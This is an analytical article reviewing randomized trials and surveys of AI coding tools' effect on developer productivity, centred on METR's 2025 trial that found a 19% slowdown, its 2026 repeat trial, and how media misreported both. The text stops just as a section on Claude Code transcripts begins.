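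Random assignment protects the comparison no matter who pays for the study. A seller can't put the best programmers in the AI group if chance decides who goes there, and the time someone takes to pass twelve tests doesn't depend on what the researchers hope to find. All three results therefore deserve more trust than a vendor's survey of satisfied customers.

Medicine has much more experience with this problem. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a 2017 review of 75 studies, which compared more than 8,000 trials, by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that a product worked. *Associations between industry involvement and study characteristics* adds that flaws in the methods, such as poor concealment of who would get which treatment, did not explain the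 difference. Some of the difference may be innocent, because companies may pay for trials mainly when a product already looks promising. But *Recommendations for a uniform assessment of publication bias related to funding source* lists several ways a sponsor can influence a trial without interfering with who gets which treatment, including the choice of comparison, selective analysis and favourable interpretation.

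Randomization makes the comparison between developers with and without Copilot fair for the task tested, but Microsoft and GitHub chose a short task that suited autocomplete.

Selective analysis is harder to judge. Peng (2024) added the three-company study to a public register of trials, under the title *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work*, in October 2024, after the trials had ended and InfoQ had reported the result. Researchers normally register a trial beforehand so that readers can check that they didn't choose the measure or method after seeing the data, but readers can't check that here. However, Cui and colleagues published the less favourable analyses and the abandoned trial, which researchers determined to promote Copilot could have left out.

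In its post about Accenture, GitHub interpreted the trial results favourably. The trial appears to be the one Cui and colleagues analysed, since the post and their paper thank several of the same people. GitHub reported 84% more successful builds, without a margin of error, and took this as a sign of better code. But Cui and colleagues found that the number of builds nearly doubled while the share that succeeded fell. For example, if a team goes from 50 successes in 100 builds to 80 in 190, it has 60% more successful builds, but its success rate has dropped from 50% to 42%.

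Maier and colleagues, who declare no competing interests, judged the web-server experiment and the three-company study to be at high risk of bias, and had "some concerns" about the Google experiment. These ratings cover the studies' methods, not their funding. Across all the productivity results they collected, those with a lower risk of bias showed smaller gains on average, though the difference could be due to chance.

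## The 2025 METR trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers

The web-server and Google experiments timed people on tasks that researchers had invented. The three-company study followed real work, but it counted pull requests, and developers can raise that count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. METR tried to avoid both problems in a randomized trial from February to June 2025. Developers brought real tasks from their own projects and had to define each task before they learned whether they could use AI for it.

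This is the trial in which Becker and colleagues found that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI.

### How the trial worked

METR looked for people who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. Of the 51 who filled in a first survey, 16 were included in the results. Most had been software engineers for over a decade. On average they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects included scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and the main compiler for the programming language Haskell. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code.

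Each developer went through the same steps:

1. The developer listed work that the project needed anyway, such as fixing bugs or adding features. METR asked for tasks of two hours or less, and for longer ones to be split up.
2. For each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and how long without.
3. METR simulated a coin flip for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI.
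4. The developer did the tasks in any order, usually recording the screen, and submitted each one as a pull request. Another developer typically reviewed it.
5. The developer reported the hours of active work before the review and any hours spent on changes afterwards.

One task came from stdlib, a collection of general-purpose functions. A function that splits text into sentences treated every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip assigned the task to be done without AI, and the developer finished in 24 minutes.

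On tasks that a coin flip assigned to the AI condition, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. METR gave most of them a Cursor subscription and a half-hour call, in which they practised having Cursor's agent edit a file in their own project and then undoing the edit. They mainly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available at the time. Most of the work took place in February and March 2025, before Claude Opus 4 came out. On the other tasks, developers could not use chatbots, agents or AI autocomplete, but they could still use a search engine.

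METR paid $150 an hour. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and the average task took two hours.

### The calculation behind the 19%

The 19% is an estimate of *S*, the ratio of the average time with AI to the average time without it, minus one. In the raw averages, tasks took 34% longer with AI, but random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the rest.

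The researchers corrected for this with a regression, a method that fits a formula to data. Their formula was

log *T* = α + β × *AI* + δ × log *F* + ε.

*T* is the time a task took, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The numbers α and δ describe how forecasts relate to actual times, and ε is whatever the formula leaves unexplained. That leaves β to measure how much tasks with the same forecast differ depending on whether the developer could use AI. The effect is then

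*S* = e^β − 1.

The estimate of β is about 0.17, which gives *S* = 0.19.

This works as long as the forecasts are related to how long tasks really take, even if they are inaccurate. For tasks without AI, the correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so its outcome could not influence the forecasts. Accounting for roughly how hard each task was also removes a lot of random variation, which is especially important in a trial this small. Even so, the 95% interval is wide, from 2% to 39% more time.

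### What developers believed

METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists to predict the result. They received a detailed description of the trial and could earn a small payment for accuracy.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 39% less |
| Machine learning specialists' prediction | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
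| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

For work that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it. Afterwards they thought they had needed 80, but the measured effect implies 119. Their estimate after the trial was cruder than their forecasts, because they gave one number for weeks of work instead of one for each task.

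The developers were better at judging which tasks suited AI than at estimating how much time it would save overall. On tasks where they had forecast that AI would save at least a third of the time, it did not slow them down. The less time they had expected it to save, the more it slowed them down. A developer's view of which tasks AI is more useful for may therefore be worth listening to, even if their estimate of the overall saving is far off.

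Joel Becker, one of the trial's two lead authors, told McKenzie in *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR* that the experiment was too small to show that people are systematically too optimistic about AI, but that it did show their reports to be unreliable. That seems right, given that the freelancers in the Copilot experiment underestimated how much AI had helped them.

Some developers may have mistaken less effort for less time. A few told METR that working with AI felt easier, and 69% of the group kept using Cursor after the trial. But others noticed no difference in effort, so this is at best part of the explanation.

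### Where the time went

METR hired programmers to watch 143 hours of screen recordings and label what the developer was doing, to within about ten seconds. The researchers dropped recordings that were partly broken, showed cheating, or had a length more than 20% off the time the developer had reported, which left 74 recordings covering 84 hours of work.

When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. Checking and cleaning up the output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%. On a 119-minute task, that is about 15 minutes. To avoid slowing the developer down, AI would have to save at least that much time elsewhere, plus the time spent on prompts.

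Developers also spent somewhat more time idle, with nothing happening on the screen. One participant, Ruby, gives a plausible reason in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. Ruby describes opening social media while a prompt ran and staying there long after it finished, though much less during the trial than in ordinary work.

The recordings may not be typical of the whole trial. The labellers started with the shorter ones, and many developers didn't record small changes they made after a review.

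### Twenty-one possible explanations

Becker and colleagues were surprised by the slowdown and examined 21 factors that might have contributed to it. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other ten. Some accounts say 20 factors because the first version of the paper listed that many, as shown in the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

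This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for the slowdown itself. It comes largely from interviews and from comparing small subsets of the tasks, and factors such as whether a developer already knew how to do a task were not randomized. The paper calls it "speculative, suggestive evidence".

#### The five with some support

Too much faith in AI may explain why developers kept using it when it slowed them down, but not why it slowed them down. They could always choose not to use AI, so if they had known when it was wasting their time, they should have done no worse than without it. But they worked without it in only about 16% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed.

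Developers lost more time to AI on tasks they knew well or could do from memory. This is based on ratings from roughly the second half of the tasks, in which developers reported their experience with that type of work and how much documentation they would need. One developer was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at points such as a commit) for the first time, and thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Another said that AI had no chance of beating the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of a project.

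Becker and colleagues suggest that familiarity also helps explain why earlier experiments found gains. It probably accounts for some of the difference between this trial and the web-server and Google experiments, where everyone started with new or unfamiliar code. It explains the three-company study less well, because those developers were doing their normal jobs and still completed more pull requests.

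The size and complexity of the projects may help explain the slowdown. Developers reported that AI did poorly with large files and with changes that affected many parts of a program. One developer had to find and remove odd changes it had made elsewhere in the code. The trial included no small, new projects for comparison, so this explanation rests mostly on what developers said.

The AI's output was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% often had to make major changes to it. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw everything away and wrote the code by hand.

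People who have worked on a project for years know things that nobody has written down. One developer described a line of code that looked unnecessary but had to stay so that the program could handle an odd case from an older version. The AI did not have this information, and the developer found such things very hard to explain in a prompt.

Project size, unreliable output and unwritten knowledge probably overlap as causes of the slowdown. A large, old project has more unwritten rules for an AI to break, and each broken rule is a reason to reject its code. This makes it difficult to say how much each cause contributed.

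#### Explanations with mixed evidence or none

AI may have slowed developers by leading them to do more than the task required. They wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use it, although this difference could be due to chance. If the extra lines were useful, some of the additional time was not wasted. But developers who said that AI had made their tasks grow were slowed less than the others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if extra work caused the slowdown.

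Another possibility is that developers submitted worse code with AI and had to repair it after review. They spent an average of 15 minutes on changes at that stage with AI, compared with 9 without it, but this difference could also be due to chance. The researchers saw no obvious difference in quality between pull requests made with and without AI.

Becker and colleagues found evidence against several simpler explanations:

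- **Cheating.** In 54 recordings of tasks where developers weren't supposed to use AI, only three showed them using it, at least once by accident.
- **A new editor.** Some developers normally used a different program to write code and switched to Cursor for the AI tasks. But those who used similar editors for both kinds of task still took 24% longer with AI.
- **Unfinished tasks.** If people had quietly abandoned the hardest tasks without AI, AI would have looked worse than it was. Developers who finished everything they had committed to still took 21% longer with it.

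### Criticisms and METR's replies

#### Sixteen people

The most common complaint is that 16 developers are too few. METR answers that it randomized tasks rather than people, and there were 246 tasks. That is enough to estimate an average effect on the work these 16 people did, but other developers may not have had the same experience. METR does not claim that the group is representative.

The main confidence interval does not account for chance in which 16 developers took part. When the researchers did account for it, most methods gave similar intervals and one gave a somewhat wider one. The main interval starts at a slowdown of only 2%, so it would not need to widen much to include zero. A slowdown is the best estimate for this group, but the evidence for it is not overwhelming.

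The evidence is weaker still for any one person. METR estimated that three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI. Ruby's interval ran from 40% less time to 200% more, so it is consistent with either a large speedup or a large slowdown. According to *On METR's AI Coding RCT*, a commentary on the trial, the developer who did best with AI took an estimated 38% less time.

#### The order of the tasks

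In *Are developers finally out of a job*, Recht (2025) objects to the trial's statistical analysis. The regression assumes that AI has the same proportional effect on everyone, and that doing one task doesn't change how long another takes. But developers chose the order of their tasks after each had been randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Someone who did the tasks without AI in the morning and the others in the evening would be more tired when using AI, and the regression would include the resulting slowdown in its estimate of AI's effect.

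METR replies that no developer reported choosing tasks this way, but it can't rule out that some did. The assumption that AI has the same effect on everyone is less of a problem, because with random assignment the regression still gives roughly an average effect when people respond differently.

Recht would prefer that METR simply report the average times for the two groups. Those averages show a larger slowdown, the uncorrected 34%, so his criticism is a better reason to doubt the precision of the 19% than to believe that AI helped. Recht concludes that people are "far too optimistic" about the gains. He also asked METR to release its data for others to analyse, and METR has since done so.

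#### Little practice with Cursor

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. When the paper came out, Willison argued that AI tools take much longer to learn than people expect, and that most developers in the trial were still learning to use them. He pointed to the one participant with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who worked faster with AI.

That example is now much weaker evidence. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had answered the survey incorrectly and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. This developer was slower with AI. Including their tasks changes the estimate for developers with more than 50 hours of Cursor use from about 25% less time with AI to about no difference.

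Nate Rush, the other lead author, replied to Willison that earlier studies had found gains among people with no more practice than these developers had. He also pointed out that more than 90% of the developers had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, and that Cursor is nearly identical to VS Code, an editor most of them already knew. The outside experts had been told how little Cursor experience the group had, and they still predicted a large gain. Rush added that testing heavy AI users could exaggerate AI's benefit, because their skills without it might have faded.

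The developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, and leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks hardly changes the result. A person who advised METR on its statistics noted, in a comment on the commentary, that 14 of the 16 developers rated themselves average or better at using Cursor by the end. This is weak evidence because the same developers misjudged how the tool affected their speed. Together, though, these points make it unlikely that a few days of practice would have removed the slowdown. Rush accepts that hundreds of hours might, but the trial can't show whether they would.

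#### Short tasks

Because METR asked for tasks of two hours or less, developers chose work from what one developer called "the small end" of their usual range. They also left out work such as design discussions and code review. METR isn't sure which way this affects the result. AI tends to do better on short, clearly defined tasks, but so do experts, who may finish them before AI could save them any time.

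Ruby describes a more worrying kind of selection: holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. Ruby also left out large, open-ended new work because it was hard to describe in advance, even though AI might have saved more time on it. If other participants did the same, the trial would have missed some of the work where AI helps most. During recruitment, METR found no sign that people were staying away for fear of losing AI, although one developer said afterwards that this would put them off joining again. Both kinds of selection became a much bigger problem in METR's repeat trial.

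#### Self-recorded time and hourly pay

The main result relies on hours reported by developers who knew which tasks they had done with AI, which could have biased their reports. To check, Becker and colleagues repeated the calculation using the length of the screen recordings. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% by the recordings and 24% by the developers' reports, which is convincing evidence that biased reporting doesn't explain the result. The comparison also shows that people can report their hours fairly accurately and still be wrong about how many hours AI saved.

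Some tasks had not been reviewed by the end of the trial, so the researchers had to estimate how long changes after review would have taken. They tested two extreme assumptions, adding an hour to the unreviewed tasks in one group and nothing to those in the other, and then the reverse. The slowdown was 14% in one case and 23% in the other.

Critics also objected to the hourly pay because it gave developers no reason to hurry. METR considered paying a bonus for each completed task, but thought that people might then split up their tasks or lower their standards. Working slowly would affect the comparison only if it differed between tasks where AI was allowed and tasks where it wasn't. It may have, since developers were also paid while waiting for the AI and spent a larger share of their time idle when they could use it. But people may normally behave this way when a tool makes them wait. A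 participant who commented on Ruby's post said that the pay went to their employer and gave them no motive to work slowly.

### What the authors do not claim

Becker and colleagues caution that their results don't show that AI fails to speed up most software developers, or people in other kinds of work. They add that the results don't rule out that more practice or better ways of using the same tools would have made the developers faster, and don't show that AI slowed these 16 people on every task.

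Becker told McKenzie that the setting was "extremely weird" and that the same things made it interesting. Few programmers know a program of a million lines as well as these developers knew theirs. According to the paper, its results are consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, where most beginners work. Beginners may also be less able to spot the mistakes that these developers spent much time correcting, but the trial included no beginners, so it didn't measure how that would affect their speed.

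The result also applies to a particular time. In the same interview, Becker said METR was not claiming that the slowdown still existed when the paper came out in July 2025. In early tests described in the paper, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked alone on tasks from some of the same projects. They could often write the core of a solution, but typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. Becker and colleagues thought better models might soon speed up even these developers, and METR began a second trial in August 2025 to find out.

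## The repeat trial that developers did not want to join

METR's second trial kept the basic design of the first, in which developers proposed their own tasks and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The 57 developers in the second trial submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories, the collections of files that make up a project. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the 47 new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

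As agents spread during 2025, a growing share of developers told METR they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published their estimates in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they did not trust them.

### The estimates

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |
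| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, new recruits | 47 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

On these figures, the returning developers went from losing time with AI to saving it. Their interval overlaps slightly with the first trial's, but a rough calculation from the widths suggests that chance alone would seldom produce so large a gap. Better tools could explain the change, but so could other differences between the trials. Six of the original 16 developers did not come back, the tasks were different, and the pay was lower.

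The new recruits' saving was small and could be due to chance. So could the difference between them and the returning developers.

METR (2026) nevertheless thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before. It bases this on conversations with participants, and calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. Relying on these conversations is slightly awkward, because the first trial showed how badly developers can misjudge AI's effect on their speed. But METR also had specific reasons to think the new estimates were too low.

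### Missing developers and missing tasks

When METR invited one of the original developers back, the developer began their reply with "I'm torn". They wanted to help but also really liked using AI. Others declined to take part. If AI helps those who declined more than those who joined, the trial understates the average time AI saves open-source developers.

A developer's refusal to join shows only that they expect a large gain from AI or dislike working without it. METR has no data on those who refused, so it can't check whether such expectations were right. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later pilot that randomly assigns people one of two AI models, so nobody has to work without AI.

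When METR surveyed the developers who did join, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another compared doing too much work without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

An invented example shows what this does to an average. Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks. AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 60% of the time on the other 40. The true average saving is

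(60 × 10% + 40 × 60%) / 100 = 30%.

Now suppose the developer knows which 40 tasks suit AI and keeps some of them out of the trial.

| Withheld from the 40 tasks that suit AI | Tasks in the trial | Saving the trial finds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30% |
| 20 | 80 | 22.5% |
| All 40 | 60 | 10% |

Random assignment doesn't correct for the withheld tasks, because it happens after the developer has chosen what to submit. The 22.5% figure is correct for the 80 tasks in the trial, but not for the developer's work as a whole, which includes the 20 withheld tasks. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would make the estimate more precise without removing this error.

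The error depends on the developer judging well where AI helps. If the developer withheld 20 of the 100 tasks at random, the result would still be 30% on average.

METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld any tasks, not the share of tasks withheld. If 40% of developers each held back a fifth of their tasks, 8% of all tasks would be missing. In the example, losing 8 of the 40 tasks that suit AI lowers the result from 30% to about 27%. METR believes selection affected a minority of both developers and tasks, which limits the error. But it also believes the missing developers include the most active users of AI, whose results might be the most interesting.

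The pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made both problems worse, since it left developers with less compensation for giving up a tool they liked. METR thinks rising expectations of AI were the main cause, but expectations and pay changed together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

### Unfinished tasks and uncertain hours

Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they had submitted if they had to work without AI. One finished none of his or her assigned no-AI tasks. If developers abandon the tasks that are going slowly, the ones they finish make work without AI look faster than it is, and the trial again understates how much time AI saves.

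Agents also made it hard to measure how long a task took, because developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent was running. If an agent runs for 40 minutes on a task that needs 10 minutes of the developer's attention, recording all 50 minutes hides most of the saving, while recording only 10 may exaggerate it, because switching back and forth probably slowed the other work. This error could push the estimate either way, and it grows when people run several agents at once.

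Even accurate records of hours would have missed some of what changed. Some developers told METR that the quality of their finished work, such as how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, differed depending on whether they could use AI. The time saved understates the benefit of AI if they used it to do a more thorough job, and overstates it if they accepted worse code. Some also said that agents had led them to take on different kinds of tasks that suited AI. Speeding up work that they would otherwise have skipped may add little value, even if the speedup is large.

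METR considers these problems less severe than the missing developers and tasks, and thinks the estimate is probably a lower bound on AI's true effect on these developers. That is reasonable, but the estimate isn't a strict lower bound, because nobody knows which way the timing errors went, and both intervals would include a small slowdown even without any selection.

### Looking for larger gains in the data

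METR released the data, and others have analysed them. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that tasks took 6% less time with AI across the whole group, then examined how much the effect varied.

TFD estimated a saving of 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the other tasks. This suggests developers have some idea where AI helps, and it fits METR's belief that the withheld tasks would have shown larger savings. But TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimentation, because higher cutoffs seemed to give larger differences, and did not try to estimate the uncertainty. The cutoff also selects longer tasks, since nobody can save an hour on a 40-minute job, so the difference may reflect task length as much as how well a task suits AI.

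The largest estimated saving for any individual developer was 25%. TFD then made a rough adjustment for selection. It assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing, that the missing tasks resembled those with large forecast savings, and that the missing developers resembled the one who gained most. This gave a saving of about 20%.

TFD deliberately uses assumptions that favour large savings, and it warns that no calculation can truly correct for missing data. The calculation also assumes that half the developers were missing, although METR thinks only a minority were. Even so, the saving could exceed 20%, because the calculation models the absent developers on those who took part and so could not detect a group whose work AI makes several times as fast.

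The size of the saving also depends on how the analyst averages it. METR's method gives the same weight to a proportional change on a short task as to one on a long task. A manager who wants to know the total hours saved would give long tasks more weight. For the returning developers, Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculated 18% less time by METR's method and 25% less in total hours. For the first trial, the same two methods gave 19% and 24% more time. Lijo counts nine returning developers in the data, where METR reports ten, and draws no further conclusion from such a small and selected group.

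### How people retold the results

In a post about how it communicates its research, METR (2025) said it had worried when publishing its first trial that people would take the slowdown to mean that AI tools were not useful in general. Ruby, a participant in the trial, thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later (*I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*). The February 2026 update should have helped, but people have given contradictory accounts of it.

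Some people presented the repeat trial as proof that AI makes developers 18% more productive. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, corrects this claim, noting that METR considered the data too compromised to be reliable. The 18% figure also comes from only ten people. METR's own *Progress Report* (2026) may have encouraged the more optimistic reading. It says the new data suggest "material acceleration", which is much stronger than "very weak evidence", although it adds that the trial method is now unreliable.

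METR's warning was about the new trial. METR did not withdraw its earlier finding of a 19% slowdown, which still stands as an estimate for 16 developers using the tools of early 2025. *METR Admits It Underestimated AI's Productivity Impact* (2026) nevertheless presents the update as a correction of METR's published estimates.

Other accounts claimed the update confirmed the slowdown, although both new estimates were time savings. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026) reported that METR could not repeat its study because developers refused to take part. It does not mention the 57 who took part or the estimates from their work. The only trial result it gives is the 2025 slowdown, so readers could easily think that nothing newer exists.

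Another mistake came from a minus sign. METR reports changes in time, so a negative number means a saving, but it also wrote of "a speedup of -18%", which a reader could take for a slowdown. That figure was for developers returning from the first trial, who had gone from taking 19% more time with AI to taking 18% less. The August 2026 research review *Vibe Coding* misreads it as a slowdown. Its results table lists the first trial as −19%, labelled a slowdown, and the returning developers in the second as −18%. The text then describes their estimate as "essentially unchanged", and the conclusion describes productivity as having "recovered only marginally".

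The mistake weakens the review's main conjecture, which is that AI's gains are real on new code and shrink or reverse in mature projects. METR's slowdown is important evidence for the second half, but the follow-up, read correctly, adds no further support. The returning developers, whom METR had originally recruited from large, mature projects, had a larger estimated time saving than the new recruits, some of whom worked on smaller and newer projects. That is the opposite of the pattern the conjecture describes, though the difference is too uncertain to refute it.

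Some coverage misreports even basic facts about the first trial. The newsletter The Ego Brief describes the trial as a study of engineers using GitHub Copilot, but Becker and colleagues report that the developers mainly used Cursor. The update has also reached fewer people than the original result. A blogger at Birchtree recalls in *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) that the slowdown had been "all over the place", but came across the February update only months after METR published it.

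The October blog post *What AI code costs you after it is written* (Vonk, 2026) reports this accurately in three sentences, giving both new estimates with their intervals and METR's warning about selection.

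## What technical workers say AI does for them

Between February and April 2026, as its trials were becoming harder to run, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.

### Who answered, and what METR asked

The respondents included 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers (only a quarter of the respondents), 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. Half regularly used Claude Code. On average they had been programming for 12 years, using AI to program for 19 months, and using agents for 7 months, so the survey provides little evidence about beginners.

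METR found its survey respondents through GitHub, academic directories, X, and its own staff and their contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, though the rate was much higher among staff and contacts. METR paid about 70% of the respondents an average of $200 each, which probably brought in some people who would otherwise have ignored the request. It still warns that respondents may have thought unusually hard about AI or hold unusual views on it. Respondents who used AI more also reported larger gains, so if keen users were more likely to reply, the medians are too high for technical workers in general.

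The speed question was about how long people's tasks would have taken without AI. Three other questions were about value, meaning what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". The Financial Times' *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?* gives their wording, which amounts to this:

- Without AI, how many months would you have needed to produce work as valuable as last month's?
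- If your team replaced you with people just like you who had no AI, "how many copies of you would it need to hire"?
- If you lost your AI tools, what fraction of your current value could you still produce?

Someone whose work had doubled in value would answer two months, two copies and one half. METR meant the first and last questions to ask the same thing, but the answers differed noticeably, and those to the last question, which asked for a fraction, implied the smallest gains. Some of the range from 1.4 to 2 may therefore come from the wording alone.

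METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025, looking back, and 2 times for March 2026. Respondents expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

METR points out that the 1.3 figure is consistent with what developers in its first trial expected at about that time, but AI slowed those developers down. The match suggests that people's beliefs about early 2025 have stayed fairly stable, but it isn't evidence that those beliefs were correct. The beliefs may still have been right for the survey's respondents, most of whom probably did quite different work from the trial's developers, who maintained large, old projects.

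### How a tenfold speed gain can be worth nothing

Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard, a page of interactive charts, in one hour instead of ten. If the dashboard helps the project only as much as one more hour of the researcher's ordinary work would have, then AI made the task ten times faster but the researcher contributed no more than they would have without it.

A few such tasks can dominate a person's answer. If the researcher builds eight of these dashboards in a 40-hour week and AI doesn't affect the other 32 hours of work, the result depends on which tasks we price:

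| What we compare | Without AI | With AI | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the tasks done before AI | 40 hours | 40 hours | 1 |
| Time for the tasks chosen because of AI | 32 + 80 = 112 hours | 40 hours | 2.8 |
| Value produced in a week, in hours of ordinary work | 40 | 32 + 8 = 40 | 1 |

The researcher could honestly give an answer close to the survey's median of three when asked how long last week's tasks would have taken without AI, and also honestly answer the value questions by saying that AI had made no difference.

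Most things people build with AI are probably worth more than this. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) explains how to use people's choices to set upper and lower limits on the gain. If a researcher didn't build a dashboard when it took ten hours but builds it now that it takes one, it is presumably worth at least one hour of other work but less than ten.

Suppose a researcher could build four dashboards, worth 8, 5, 2 and 1 hours of ordinary work. If each takes ten hours without AI, the researcher builds none of them. If each takes one hour with AI, all four are worth building, although the last only breaks even. After subtracting the hour spent on each, the gain is 7 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 12 hours. Counting the time saved on the tasks done before AI gives a gain of zero, because the researcher built no dashboards then. Counting the time saved on the tasks done with AI gives 36 hours,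 nine for each dashboard.

In general, if AI cuts the time for a task from *t*₀ to *t*₁ and the number of times someone does it goes from *x*₀ to *x*₁, then

(*t*₀ − *t*₁) × *x*₀ ≤ value gain ≤ (*t*₀ − *t*₁) × *x*₁.

For the dashboards, this gives 0 ≤ 12 ≤ 36. The limits are close together when AI hardly changes what people do. They are very far apart for what Cunningham and Whitfill call "Cadillac tasks", which people would never have done by hand but do often once AI makes them quick. One of the two began building personal apps when Claude Code could produce a working one from a single request. This cut the work from months to minutes, but he had built almost no such apps before, which suggests they weren't worth much to him. Cunningham and Whitfill think tasks like these partly explain why workers report being 2 to 10 times as productive while national economic growth remains modest.

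The inequality depends on people knowing how much AI helps and spending their time where it is most useful. METR (2026) acknowledges that the order can reverse, such as when people misjudge AI or use it on some tasks mainly to learn. The first trial is a good reason to take this seriously, since its developers kept choosing AI even though it slowed them down. A researcher who overrates dashboards could spend eight hours a week on ones nobody opens, and the value gain would then be negative.

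Sorting old tasks into broad categories doesn't fully solve the problem either. METR discusses Tamkin and McCrory's estimate that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by roughly 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for tasks making up about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%, making them five times as fast. The gain is about 0.11 × ln 5, where the logarithm allows for people doing more of a task as it gets faster. The estimate takes the 11% from the mix of work before AI and the 80% from requests that people chose to bring to Claude. Someone may spend as much time as before on "preparing reports" but write different reports that suit a chatbot. METR therefore thinks the 17% is probably too high.

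METR was surprised that the survey's answers about speed and value were not further apart. It had expected more people like an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week making a website that would have taken thirty times as long by hand. That website alone would make the academic 3.9 times as fast over the week. The gap may be small because people kept thinking about speed when they answered the value questions, which METR says is common in surveys.

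Time saved and value gained are hard to separate, even for someone who tries. A data columnist at the Financial Times answered METR's questions about his own job and guessed that the previous month's work would have taken an extra week without AI. But he thought two days of that week would have gone on additions readers might not have missed. He then estimated that he could produce 80% of his current value without AI, which would make his work 1.25 times as valuable with it.

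### How well the answers stand up

METR checked how well each person's answers agreed with one another. The measures of value were moderately correlated, as you would expect if people had a stable view of their own gain. METR also gave penalty points for suspicious answers, such as claiming more experience with AI agents than with AI tools of any kind, and removed the 10 worst of 359 responses. Only about a third of respondents triggered no warnings, and the most common problem was dividing working time into shares that added up to far more than 100%. A stricter or looser filter hardly changes most of the main results, but it can change the threefold median for speed.

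Consistent answers are weak evidence of accuracy, because someone who overestimates AI's benefit can do so in every answer. METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group METR examined. They knew that developers in the first trial had misjudged AI, which may have made them more accurate or too cautious. Their work may also suit AI less. METR leans weakly towards the view that this knowledge made them more accurate, but the survey can't show which explanation is correct.

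METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value measures. It could see public results for two and is confident that both were exaggerating. It doubted another two because what they described didn't fit its sense of what agents can do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR suspects the gain was more in quantity than in value. The other two gave too little information to judge.

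METR could not confirm any of the seven tenfold claims. The review was informal, and METR admits that it left much room for its own bias. Valuable work inside a company may also leave no public trace. The survey's medians would be the same if all seven claims had been fivefold, so these cases are better evidence against tenfold claims than against the survey's typical answers.

As another check, METR asked how much salary people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29%, which seems roughly consistent with a large gain. But METR had to rely on an AI model's guesses of people's salaries, and some respondents offered more than their entire estimated pay. Employees also have little reason to pay for a benefit that goes mostly to their employer. METR suggests that a future survey actually take away some people's access for a month, which would make the question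 much harder to answer carelessly.

### Estimating the gain from transcripts

In a separate study, a METR researcher analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts, which record what a person typed to the agent and what the agent did. Seven technical staff had produced them in January 2026, and the researcher wanted to see whether such transcripts could replace expensive trials.

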